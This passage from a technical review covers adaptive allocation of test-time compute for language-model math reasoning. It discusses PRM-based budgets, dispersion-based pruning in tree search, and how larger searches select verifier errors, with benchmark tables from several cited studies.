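With no cap on N, the chance of success is provably at least C(1 − β), where β is the chance that the true success probability lies below the bound. For C = 0.99 and β = 0.10, that minimum is about 89%. The guarantee has the same limits as the bound and holds only on average across questions, not for each one.

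The formula also assumes that the final selector always returns a correct solution if one was generated. A real PRM can select a wrong one, so the formula controls only coverage, the probability that at least one generated solution is correct.

### Setting the budget

In best-of-N, the PRM scores the question before the generator writes anything. The formula converts the lower bound into N, capped at 64, so any question with a lower bound below about 0.07 gets all 64 samples.

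The standard beam search in these experiments keeps eight prefixes and generates eight continuations of each. Park and colleagues adapt it in two ways:

- **Varying the continuations.** The program keeps all eight prefixes, calculates N from the lowest of their lower bounds, and divides it among them. If the lowest bound is 0.20, N is 21 and each prefix gets three continuations.
- **Varying the prefixes.** Each prefix still gets eight continuations, but the program keeps as few prefixes as it can. It goes down the ranking until the continuations available are enough for the lower bound of the last prefix included. If the two highest bounds are 0.40 and 0.35, one prefix would supply 8 continuations where 10 are necessary, while two supply 16 where 11 are necessary. The program keeps two.

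The first version is cautious, because a single prefix with a bound of 0.05 raises the budget to the maximum for all eight prefixes. The second can narrow the search abruptly. If the best prefix has a lower bound above 0.44, the program drops all the others, even if they take different routes that would protect against an error in the best one.

Both versions treat each continuation as a complete attempt. But in beam search, a correct path has to survive the PRM's selection several times.

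### Savings and accuracy

Park and colleagues tested the method with a target of 0.99 and the 10% quantile. The table shows best-of-N on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Generator | Best-of-64 | Adaptive | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 46.2% | 40.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 62.2% | 23.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 76.6% | 75.4% | 15.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.4% | 83.7% | 15.0 |
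| R1-Llama-8B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 22.0 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 85.7% | 20.1 |

The method used 36% to 77% fewer samples and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy. It generated about four times as many samples for the hardest of the five difficulty levels as for the easiest. On AIME it saved less than 10% of samples, because almost every problem reached the cap.

Without the correction, the same PRM allowed barely more than one sample per problem, so accuracy was no better than with a single sample. A budget of one requires a score of at least 0.99, which this PRM gave to nearly every bare question. It also gave all six generators the same budget, because a question alone does not indicate which generator will answer it.

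The correction mattered less with the Math-Shepherd PRM. For Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, it lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 83.5% and increased the number of samples from 5.5 to 6.7. It had a larger effect for Llama-3.2-1B, raising accuracy from 32% to 36% but increasing the number of samples from 5.5 to 41.

The next table shows beam search results on MATH500, again with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The percentages in brackets are how much each version generated relative to the standard search.

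| Generator | Standard beam search | Varying the prefixes | Varying the continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.6% | 51.8% (90%) | 53.2% (99%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.4% | 65.0% (53%) | 67.4% (67%) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 80.6% | 78.4% (55%) | 81.0% (60%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.8% | 85.4% (53%) | 85.6% (58%) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 70.2% | 83.2% (36%) | 85.4% (40%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 82.8% | 84.6% (33%) | 87.4% (37%) |

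Varying the continuations was more accurate than varying the prefixes for every generator, and usually used only slightly more computation. On AIME, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 13 of 60 problems with standard beam search, 11 with varied continuations and 9 with varied prefixes. Each beam search result comes from a single run, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance.

The large gains for the two R1 models probably reflect the weakness of standard beam search more than the quality of the allocation. For R1-Llama-8B, standard beam search scored only three points higher than a single sample, although it generated far more text. Searching less may have helped simply because the PRM had fewer opportunities to make bad selections.

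The effect of an imperfect selector is clearest with ReasonEval-7B. On MATH500, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 79.9% of problems with a single sample and 75.0% with best-of-64. The adaptive method reached 79.5% with about ten samples. The formula's implication that 64 samples are never worse than ten holds only for coverage.

### The hardest problems

The formula gives the largest budget to the problems the generator is least likely to solve. Park and colleagues call this choice optimistic and mention two alternatives: answering "I don't know" and passing the problem to a more capable model.

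A program that divides a limited budget among several problems should compare how much one more sample of each would help. If each sample of a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that the first success comes right after k failures is p(1 − p)^k. Take three problems with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, and a budget of 28 samples. The best division is 6, 22 and 0, which solves 1.89 problems on average. Giving the 22 samples to the hardest problem instead of the middle one solves only 1.18. The hardest problem should get the most samples only when the budget is large enough to give it a reasonable chance of being solved. With a budget of 283, for example, the best division is 9, 44 and 230.

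*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested Park and colleagues' formula in this setting, with an average of 16 samples per problem and a target of 0.95. Bae supplied the true success probabilities, so any failure came from the formula, not the verifier. The table shows how much coverage the formula and the best possible division of the same budget each gain over giving every problem 16 samples.

| Problems and generator | Mean success probability | Best possible gain | Share of it that the formula achieved |
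|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 0.013 | 8.4 points | 0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 0.074 | 6.0 points | 2% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 0.093 | 7.4 points | 13% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.268 | 6.3 points | 50% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.479 | 7.6 points | 74% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 1.9 points | 93% |

These generators are old, but the pattern depends on the budget and the success probability, not the model. The formula achieved at least half of the possible gain when the product of the average number of samples and the mean success probability was 4 or more, and at most 13% when the product was 1.5 or less. A strong current model could fall in the same range on very hard problems. The test isn't evidence against using the formula to save samples on easy problems, which is what Park and colleagues mainly did.

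To give up on hopeless problems, a program must identify them, and small prediction errors can waste many samples. *Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to predict success probabilities from the question and divided the budget by expected gain. Some problems could get no samples and a default reply of "I don't know". In the programming tests, half of the problems had a success probability of zero. If the model predicted 1% for such a problem, the expected gain from many samples looked large, and at high budgets the method did worse than uniform sampling. Grouping problems with similar predictions and giving every problem in a group the same budget avoided this loss. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar grouping, with smaller budgets for both easy and probably unsolvable problems.

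A program can avoid the prediction if it can check answers reliably. The method in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (Zuo and Zhu, 2025) generates a few samples for every unsolved problem in each round and drops a problem once a sample scores high enough. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by up to 11 points over uniform sampling. Bae found that more elaborate policies beat this kind of round-by-round sampling only when they had good information about each problem, such as a related model's past results on it. With that information, Pythia-1.4B solved 27% of MATH problems, up from 14%.

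Generating many continuations for hard problems is less worthwhile when a learned verifier judges the solutions. Bae tested a Qwen PRM on the MATH500 problems that Llama-3.1-8B solves less than 30% of the time. At a threshold that 1% of wrong solutions would pass, the PRM accepted only 15% of the correct ones. Even if generating many continuations produces a correct solution, the PRM will often reject it. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) also reports smaller gains from adaptive search on the hardest level of MATH500 and attributes them to less reliable verification.

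Whether "I don't know" is the better response depends partly on how harmful a wrong answer would be. A program should give up only if an upper bound on the success probability, such as the PRM's 90% output, is very low. The lower bound that sets the budget isn't enough, because a value near zero means only that the problem might be hopeless. The unusual cookie opening shows that a prefix with a low bound can still have a success probability of 0.95. Park and colleagues' labels are coarse for this purpose because they are based on only eight continuations per prefix. A prefix with a success probability of 0.1 produces no successes in eight attempts 43% of the time, although 44 continuations would almost certainly include a correct one.

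### Uncertainty-Aware Allocation

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that much of a search is repetitive. In a beam search on GSM8K, the text embeddings of most continuations of the same prefix had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The more similar the continuations were, the fewer distinct answers they tended to reach. When the candidates for the next step from a prefix were similar, the continuations that followed tended to be similar too. A program can therefore estimate how repetitive a branch will be before generating it.

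The measure of variety is the average cosine distance between siblings:

dispersion = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of siblings

The vectors come from the generator's internal state at the last token of each step, so the calculation needs no extra model. Suppose three siblings for the cookie problem are "4 × 2 = 8 dozen", a slight rewording of it, and "each batch holds 24 cookies". If the pairwise similarities are 0.98, 0.62 and 0.60, the dispersion is (0.02 + 0.38 + 0.40)/3 = 0.27.

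At each step of a beam search, the program rescales the dispersions of all the prefixes so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It applies two rules to every prefix whose rescaled dispersion is below 0.5:

1. **Pruning.** It keeps only the two siblings with the highest values.
2. **Budgeting.** It generates two continuations of each sibling it keeps, instead of the usual four.

Together, the rules can reduce sixteen continuations to four. The program changes nothing above the threshold. It still uses the verifier's score to choose which siblings survive, and uses the dispersion only to set their number.

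The rescaling makes the threshold relative. Raw dispersions of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.40 become 0, 0.4 and 1, so the program cuts the budgets for the first two prefixes even though all three have varied siblings. This lets one threshold work across models and datasets, but some prefix nearly always gets a smaller budget.

### The sample-size bound

Huang and colleagues support the method with a bound on how many sampled steps are enough to estimate the generator's remaining uncertainty about its final answer. They measure that uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a step always leads to the same answer. To estimate its average to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to sample

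n ≥ [2 × min(L²U, R²/4) / ε² + 2R / (3ε)] × ln(2/δ)

Here U is the dispersion, R is the logarithm of the number of possible answers, and L limits how fast the entropy can change as the embedding changes. A smaller U gives a smaller n. With two possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 106 samples in the worst case and 18 when U is zero. The method uses four and two, so the bound supports using fewer samples when U is small, but not these specific numbers.

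The bound assumes that steps with similar embeddings leave similar amounts of uncertainty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail for steps that differ by one digit or sign. Because the rule sets the budget for later steps, they must also assume that low dispersion at one step carries over to the next. They find a positive correlation on average but don't estimate how strong it has to be. The bound doesn't cover the risk of pruning a correct branch.

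Even when the first assumption holds, entropy can fail to distinguish a right step from a wrong one. The step "8 × 12 = 96" almost always leads to the answer 6, and "8 × 10 = 80" almost always leads to 5. Both have an entropy near zero, so a few samples are enough to estimate the average, even though only one of the steps is right. The proof also works with success probability in place of entropy, but then two steps with nearly identical embeddings have success probabilities near 1 and 0, which breaks the assumption that similar steps behave similarly.

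### Results for beam search and tree search

The table shows the results when a PRM guided the search. Each program took a majority vote over the finished solutions.

| Generator and search | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, beam search | GSM8K | 91.3% | 90.0% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, beam search | MATH-500 | 59.3% | 58.0% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, beam search | AIME 2024 | 8.9% | 6.7% | 13% |
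| Llama-3.1-8B, MCTS | GSM8K | 92.0% | 91.3% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MCTS | MATH-500 | 63.0% | 65.0% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MCTS | AIME 2024 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B, beam search | GSM8K | 97.5% | 98.5% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B, beam search | MATH-500 | 86.3% | 86.0% | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B, beam search | AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B, MCTS | GSM8K | 98.0% | 99.0% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B, MCTS | MATH-500 | 84.0% | 84.0% | 35% |
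| Qwen3-32B, MCTS | AIME 2024 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 31% |

Huang and colleagues repeated all twelve tests with the generator's own confidence in place of the PRM. One of these repeats produced the largest saving. With MCTS and Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, token use fell from 134,000 to 14,000 per problem and accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. Across all 24 tests, accuracy rose in ten, fell in ten and stayed the same in four. The largest fall was 3.3 points on AIME, or about one problem. The losses were most consistent for beam search with Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy fell in five of six tests and was unchanged in the sixth.

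The method saves tokens, but it is less clear that dispersion identifies the right places to cut. Huang and colleagues compare their method with the full-width search and with LiteSearch, an earlier method that used fewer tokens but was less accurate. They don't compare it with a search that is narrower everywhere and uses the same number of tokens. The savings from pruning and budgeting also overlap. In PRM-guided beam search on GSM8K, pruning alone reduced tokens from 2,840 to 2,360, budgeting alone to 2,220, and both together to 2,210.

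### The generator's variety and the verifier's doubt

Dispersion measures how much the generator's proposals vary, not whether the verifier's scores are reliable. For example, "4 × 2 = 8 dozen" and "each batch holds 24 cookies" are far apart in meaning, so the dispersion is high, but a PRM trained on many such steps can score both with little uncertainty. If every sibling is instead "8 × 10 = 80 cookies", the dispersion is almost zero, so the program treats the prefix as certain and cuts its budget, even if an ensemble or dropout would show that the PRM's scores are doubtful.

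*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls shared errors of this kind self-consistent, meaning that a model gives the same wrong answer in all fifteen samples and in its most likely response. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem matched was 49% with reasoning and 30% without. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. It also made errors less frequent, so agreement isn't necessarily a worse sign of correctness overall. These results concern final answers rather than sibling steps, but they show that samples can vary little and still be wrong, even when a model reasons at length.

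When a model's internal states are unavailable, Huang and colleagues replace the embeddings with the variance of the siblings' PRM scores. This variance doesn't measure the verifier's uncertainty either, only how much the scores differ between sibling steps. If the PRM gives four copies of the same mistake 0.90 each, the variance is zero, no matter how uncertain each score is.

The two ways of setting a budget can therefore give opposite results for the same prefix. Suppose all four siblings are versions of "4 × 2 = 8 dozen", and the generator then treats a dozen as ten 80% of the time. Uncertainty-Aware Allocation may keep two siblings with two continuations each. The chance that at least one of those four continuations uses twelve is 59%, compared with 97% for all sixteen. Instance-adaptive scaling with an accurate lower bound of 0.20 would generate 21 continuations. But if the PRM makes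 the same error as the generator and gives "8 dozen" a lower bound of 0.90, instance-adaptive scaling would generate only two.

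## Why more search finds the verifier's errors

Each extra candidate makes it more likely that a search includes a correct solution, but also that the verifier scores a wrong one too high. Picking the highest-scoring candidate tends to favor those the verifier has overrated, so the scores of the chosen candidates are less reliable than the verifier's scores in general. In some cases, the accuracy of the chosen solutions falls as the search grows.

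### The highest score is usually too high

Suppose M candidates are equally good, and the verifier gives each one a score of

score = q + σZ

where q is the true value, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Z is a separate standard normal draw for each candidate. Every score is right on average. But the candidates differ only in their noise, so the program always picks the one with the largest Z, and

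average highest score = q + σ × κ

where κ is the average of the largest of M standard normal draws. The table uses a true value of 0.60 and a noise standard deviation of 0.10. The last column shows how often at least one score exceeds 0.8.

| Candidates | κ | Average highest score | Some score above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.70 | 9% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.78 | 31% |
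| 256 | 2.83 | 0.88 | 99.7% |

A rule that stops at a score of 0.8 would rarely stop wrongly with a single candidate but would almost always do so with 256. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for business decisions in *The optimizer's curse*, where the option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated. The correction that moves each score towards the average for similar solutions is a Bayesian adjustment of the kind they recommend.

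Equally good candidates are the worst case. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves, for a related selection problem, that real differences between candidates can only reduce the bias. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for normally distributed differences. If the true values have a standard deviation of s, the highest score is too high by an average of

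κ × σ² / √(s² + σ²)

With s and σ both at 0.10 and 16 candidates, the winner's score is 0.25 above the average candidate's. Half of that lead is real and half is noise. With 256 candidates, the lead is 0.40, split the same way. More candidates therefore still give a better choice here, even though the winner's score overstates its quality by more.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in programs where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps whichever version does best on a small test set. With 16 test questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on the test set than on new questions. With 256 questions, which made the scores less noisy, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The noise came from the small test sets rather than a learned verifier, but the selection works the same way.

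Calibration over a mixed set of problems doesn't prevent search from finding the verifier's errors. A verifier can be calibrated overall because it separates easy problems from hard ones, even if the differences between its scores for the same problem are mostly noise. Search compares only candidates for the same problem, so it tends to pick ones whose scores are too high. This error adds to any average overestimation, so correcting the average doesn't remove it.

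### A case of confident error

Accuracy can fall if the verifier's worst errors are at the very top of its ranking. Suppose a generator's solutions have the following accuracy, depending on where the verifier ranks them:

| Position in the verifier's ranking | Share that is correct |
|---|---|
| Lower half | 40% |
| 50th to 99th percentile | 80% |
| Top 1% | 20% |

The top 1% might consist mostly of tidy solutions with a mistake that the verifier can't detect. A random solution is correct 59.4% of the time.

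Best-of-N returns a solution from the lower half only if all N samples fall there, which has probability 0.5^N. It returns one from the top 1% if at least one sample falls there, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. Otherwise it returns one from the middle group. Its accuracy is therefore

0.4 × 0.5^N + 0.8 × (0.99^N − 0.5^N) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.99^N)

which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.99^N − 0.4 × 0.5^N.

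| N | Chance of returning a top-1% solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 2% | 68.8% |
| 6 | 6% | 75.9% |
| 16 | 15% | 71.1% |
| 32 | 28% | 63.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 42.0% |

Accuracy peaks at N = 6. From N = 42 onwards, best-of-N is worse than returning a single random solution, although the average winning score keeps rising. A penalty for uncertainty would help only if the verifier's uncertainty were higher for the top 1% than for the rest.

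The fault would barely show up in ordinary tests of the verifier. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, this verifier ranks the correct one higher 69.5% of the time. If the top 1% were as accurate as the middle group, the figure would be 70.8%.

### Finding the best N

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, study this problem for any verifier. Let Q(u) be the share of correct solutions at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The best rank among N random solutions has density N × u^(N−1), so

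accuracy of best-of-N = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

One more sample matters only if it beats the current best. The chance that the current best is below rank u and the new sample is above it is u^N × (1 − u). Each rise or fall in Q contributes its size multiplied by this chance. In the example, Q rises by 0.4 at rank 0.5 and falls by 0.6 at rank 0.99, so the gain from one more sample is

0.4 × 0.5^N × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.99^N × 0.01

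This is +0.0005 at N = 5 and −0.0025 at N = 6, so the sixth sample helps slightly and the seventh does harm.

As N grows, the formula gives more weight to the top ranks. Gui and colleagues use this to prove that the accuracy of best-of-N, plotted against N, cannot change direction more often than Q does. If Q never falls as rank rises, extra samples never hurt. If Q rises and then falls once, the accuracy of best-of-N has at most one peak, so once an extra sample stops helping, no later one will.

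A simple rule for such a verifier is therefore to increase N until the estimated gain is zero or negative. This rule sets one N in advance for a whole type of task, whereas the threshold rules for best-of-N set it for each problem during sampling. The first rule may stop at too small an N if Q has several peaks, which can happen when easy and hard problems are averaged together.

The rule needs solutions already labeled as correct or incorrect, from the same generator and the same kind of task. In their main test on public data, Gui and colleagues used about 500 problems with 32 responses each for each task, or roughly 16,000 labels per task. A program can produce these labels if it can check the answers, but the method is of little use where nobody knows which responses are right.

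Such a pool also can't show how accurate best-of-n is when n is larger than the pool. If the faulty region in the example were the top 0.01% instead of the top 1%, it would lower the accuracy of best-of-32 by only 0.2 points, but best-of-10,000 would again be correct just 42% of the time. Gui and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any finite pool, because a fault at the very top can always be small enough to be absent from the pool.

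### Which errors make accuracy fall

Whether accuracy eventually falls depends on how common extreme errors are. Gui and colleagues analyse scores that equal true quality plus noise, where true quality has a fixed maximum:

- With normal noise of the same size for every solution, more samples never reduce average quality.
- With Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often, quality levels off below the maximum.
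- With heavy-tailed noise, such as Student's t, quality eventually returns to that of a random solution. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error, which is about as likely for a bad solution as for a good one.
- If the noise is largest for the worst solutions, quality can end up below that of a random solution, even when the noise is normal.

In one simulation with larger noise for worse solutions, the verifier ranked 83% of pairs correctly, yet quality still declined after 32 samples.

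Real reward models did better than these theoretical cases might suggest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks. The top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response in only six of the 65 combinations, all involving the same set of Python tasks. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at N = 32. With three other models, accuracy fell with every increase in N, by a total of 7.6 to 17.1 points. High-scoring wrong programs tended to look more polished than other wrong programs. They were about 13% longer and more often had valid syntax and a description of what the function did.

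The researchers then chose a maximum N on half of the problems and tested it on the other half. For the six bad combinations, this raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. Choosing a response at random, with higher-ranked responses more likely to be picked, did equally well. Across all 65 combinations, limiting N added less than one point.

Checking the top of the ranking was not clearly better than a standard accuracy test at predicting where choosing the highest-scored response would help. The six bad verifiers ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly on the Python tasks, so a standard test would have flagged them too. The failure in the worked example, where a generally good verifier is wrong only at the top, did not appear in these data, but a pool of 32 responses could easily miss it.

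Gui and colleagues generated 256 solutions to each math problem and scored them with four reward models that score complete responses. When the models were given both the question and the solution, accuracy never fell by a statistically significant amount. At least one PRM is a clear counterexample. ReasonEval-7B's choice among 64 R1-Qwen-7B solutions was less accurate than a single sample.

### How errors accumulate in step-by-step search

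A search that selects after every step gives the verifier many more chances to make a harmful error. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses a search that keeps only the highest-scored prefix. This search fails as soon as a prefix that cannot lead to a correct answer outscores every prefix that still can.

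Suppose one good prefix competes with three hopeless ones, and its score is on average two noise standard deviations higher than theirs. A hopeless prefix still scores highest 18% of the time. With 15 hopeless prefixes, this rises to 41%. A weak generator therefore does harm in two ways, by producing fewer good prefixes and more hopeless ones that might get a lucky score.

Joo and Klabjan warn that generating more candidates may not help, because it also adds hopeless ones. But under their assumption of equal normal noise, the extra good prefixes more than compensate. Four good prefixes and 60 hopeless ones are in the same proportion as one and 15, but a hopeless prefix ranks first only 20% of the time. Accuracy falls with more candidates only if the verifier's errors are worse than this noise, for example if it overrates every prefix that contains a particular mistake.

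Under any kind of noise, the risk of failure grows with the number of steps. With a 5% chance of a fatal choice at each step, 40% of searches fail within ten steps and 79% within thirty. Keeping several prefixes reduces the risk, because the search then fails only if hopeless prefixes fill the whole beam. It helps less if the prefixes are near-copies that contain the same overrated mistake.

### Beam search against repeated sampling

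The scaling-flaws study by Yu and colleagues shows how large these losses can be. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators and tested them on GSM8K and on 500 problems from MATH. Two kinds of verifier guided the beam search, a value model and a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data. The search generated eight candidate next steps for every prefix it kept. They compared the coverage of the finished solutions with that of the same number of independent samples, averaged over three runs.

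Search beat repeated sampling when each produced a single solution. With the PRM on GSM8K, search started more than 20 points ahead, but repeated sampling overtook it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. With the value model on MATH, repeated sampling caught up at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search fell behind even though it generated roughly eight times as many steps.

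The next table shows the difference in coverage for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean search had higher coverage. For each of the last two rows, the researchers left the row's difficulty level out of the training data.

| Difficulty of the problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
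| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training data | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training data | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At 32 solutions, the losses are generally larger on harder problems, where search should be most useful. Distribution shift adds 6.5 to 8.9 points to the value model's losses but only 1.3 to 2.3 points to the PRM's. Each level has about 100 problems, so the small changes for the PRM may be due to chance. Yu and colleagues also suspect that noisy labels in the Math-Shepherd data made the PRM worse.

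To find the cause, they examined searches that used the value model to keep eight of 64 candidates at each step. They counted a prefix as valid if at least one of several continuations from it reached the correct answer, using four continuations on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. A search can fail because the generator writes no valid prefix at some step, or because the program drops all the valid prefixes it wrote. Dropping the valid prefixes accounted for 77% to 89% of failures across the six combinations of generator and test set. These failures were most common when few of the candidates were valid.

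These percentages probably overstate the verifier's mistakes somewhat. A prefix counts as valid with just one success in 16, so some of the prefixes the program dropped had only a small chance of success. The researchers didn't repeat the analysis for the PRM.

Another test by Yu and colleagues gives more direct evidence against the value model. Instead of keeping the eight candidates with the highest scores, they drew candidates at random, favoring higher scores. The program then kept at least one valid prefix more often on every test set. On MATH, the most random of the three settings did best, with an improvement of 6.1 points. If scores run from 0 to 1, that setting makes the highest-scored candidate at most 1.11 times as likely to be drawn as the lowest. An almost random choice therefore kept a valid prefix more often than the value model's ranking did. Group Thompson Sampling also adds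 randomness, but it adds more where the value model is uncertain.

Measuring coverage gives repeated sampling an advantage over search, because independent solutions vary more than solutions that share their early steps. As with the results for Group Thompson Sampling, coverage doesn't show which method would do better when the verifier has to choose one answer.

### Good prefixes with low scores

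These losses can also come from scores that are too low, which lead a search to drop a good prefix. This might happen to the cookie solution that starts with 1.5 cookies per batch.

Generating more candidates can make this worse. Suppose every valid prefix for a problem takes an unusual route and scores near the 90th percentile. A program that keeps eight of 64 candidates accepts anything above about the 87th percentile, so some valid prefixes survive. If it keeps eight of 256, the cutoff rises to about the 97th percentile and the program drops all the valid prefixes. This may be one reason that, in tests by Yu and colleagues, generating more candidates for a beam of fixed size did not help and sometimes reduced coverage.

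How much damage each error does depends on how the program uses the scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that high scores for wrong steps are worse. In best-of-N, they limit the accuracy that any number of samples can reach, while low scores for correct solutions mainly increase the number of samples needed.

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for a search that can recognise a correct solution. Following a hopeless prefix wastes only limited work, but abandoning a good one can cut off the only route to a solution. If a search checks the correct route ten times and the checks are independent, the verifier can wrongly reject it in at most about 1% of checks for the route to survive in 90% of searches. With thirty checks, the limit is about 0.35%.

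Beam search is vulnerable to both errors. It can't return to a dropped prefix, and a verifier often chooses the final answer too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that dropping a prefix is safe only if a sound test shows it can't succeed, and learned verifiers generally provide no such guarantee.

### Tree search against best-of-8

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares several searches by the accuracy of the single answer each returns. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Token counts in the table are relative to best-of-8.

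| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% | 1.0 |
| Beam search, four prefixes | 71.9% | 2.6 |
| One prefix, best of 6 next steps | 71.6% | 0.7 |
| One prefix, best of 20 next steps | 71.2% | 2.3 |
| One prefix, adaptive number of next steps | 71.4% | 1.7 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 10.9 |

None of the searches was significantly better than best-of-8. The adaptive method, which applies Weitzman's stopping rule at every step, was 1.3 points less accurate than best-of-8, a significant difference. Raising the number of candidate steps from 6 to 20 didn't help either. Both results fit the selection effect, since the program found higher-scoring steps but not better solutions.

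The PRM's score was less reliable early in a solution. Its correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search depends on these early scores, while best-of-8 uses only the scores of finished solutions. Even so, best-of-8 missed many correct answers. At least one of the eight solutions was correct 79.8% of the time, but in many of those cases best-of-8 chose a wrong one.

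The significance tests use only 23 observations. The paper calls these "problems", but each is a collection of problems. Some collections contain a few dozen questions or fewer. With so few observations, the tests could easily miss a difference of one point in either direction.

A single benchmark can also change which method has the higher average. On MMLU-STEM, Monte Carlo tree search scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. Without MMLU-STEM, the averages would be 73.0% for tree search and 72.6% for best-of-8. Tree search would still need almost eleven times as many tokens, so the study is stronger evidence that tree search was inefficient than that it was less accurate. The study also covers only one generator and one PRM, and dropout tree search beat best-of-N in tests with other combinations of the two.

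### When the search rule is at fault

A search that gets worse with more computation can sometimes be improved by changing how it chooses steps, without a better verifier. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, using Llama2-7B as the generator and a value model built on the same network. Their baseline was a tree search with the AlphaZero rule, which adds a bonus for steps that the generator favors and the search has rarely visited.

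The tests used GSM8K and Game24, where the task is to combine four numbers to make 24. When the baseline gave wrong answers, it had made most of its visits to a few steps and hardly explored the others. The problem grew with the budget, because the baseline usually picks the step with the most visits.

Their method, ReSCALE, divides the visits more evenly. With eight candidate steps and a budget of 24 visits, for example, it works as follows:

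1. It visits each of the eight steps once and keeps the best four.
2. It visits each of those twice and keeps the best two.
3. It visits each of those four times and picks the better one.

The ranking combines the generator's probability for a step, a random term and the value model's estimates. A step with a low initial value can therefore rise in the ranking if its continuations score well.

| Budget | GSM8K, AlphaZero rule | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game24, AlphaZero rule | Game24, ReSCALE |
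|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

With the same generator and value model, accuracy fell between the medium and large budgets under the AlphaZero rule but kept rising under ReSCALE. In a separate test on GSM8K, going back to the AlphaZero rule for the first choice lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, while removing the random term lowered it by 1.7. Dividing the visits evenly therefore mattered more than adding the random term.

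The value model still made errors, but they caused a growing loss under the AlphaZero rule and not under ReSCALE. A more accurate value model might also have prevented that loss. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) supports the same idea with a proof that search can limit how far a verifier's errors multiply by sometimes going back and removing earlier steps. It leaves open whether ordinary training produces verifiers that meet the proof's assumptions.

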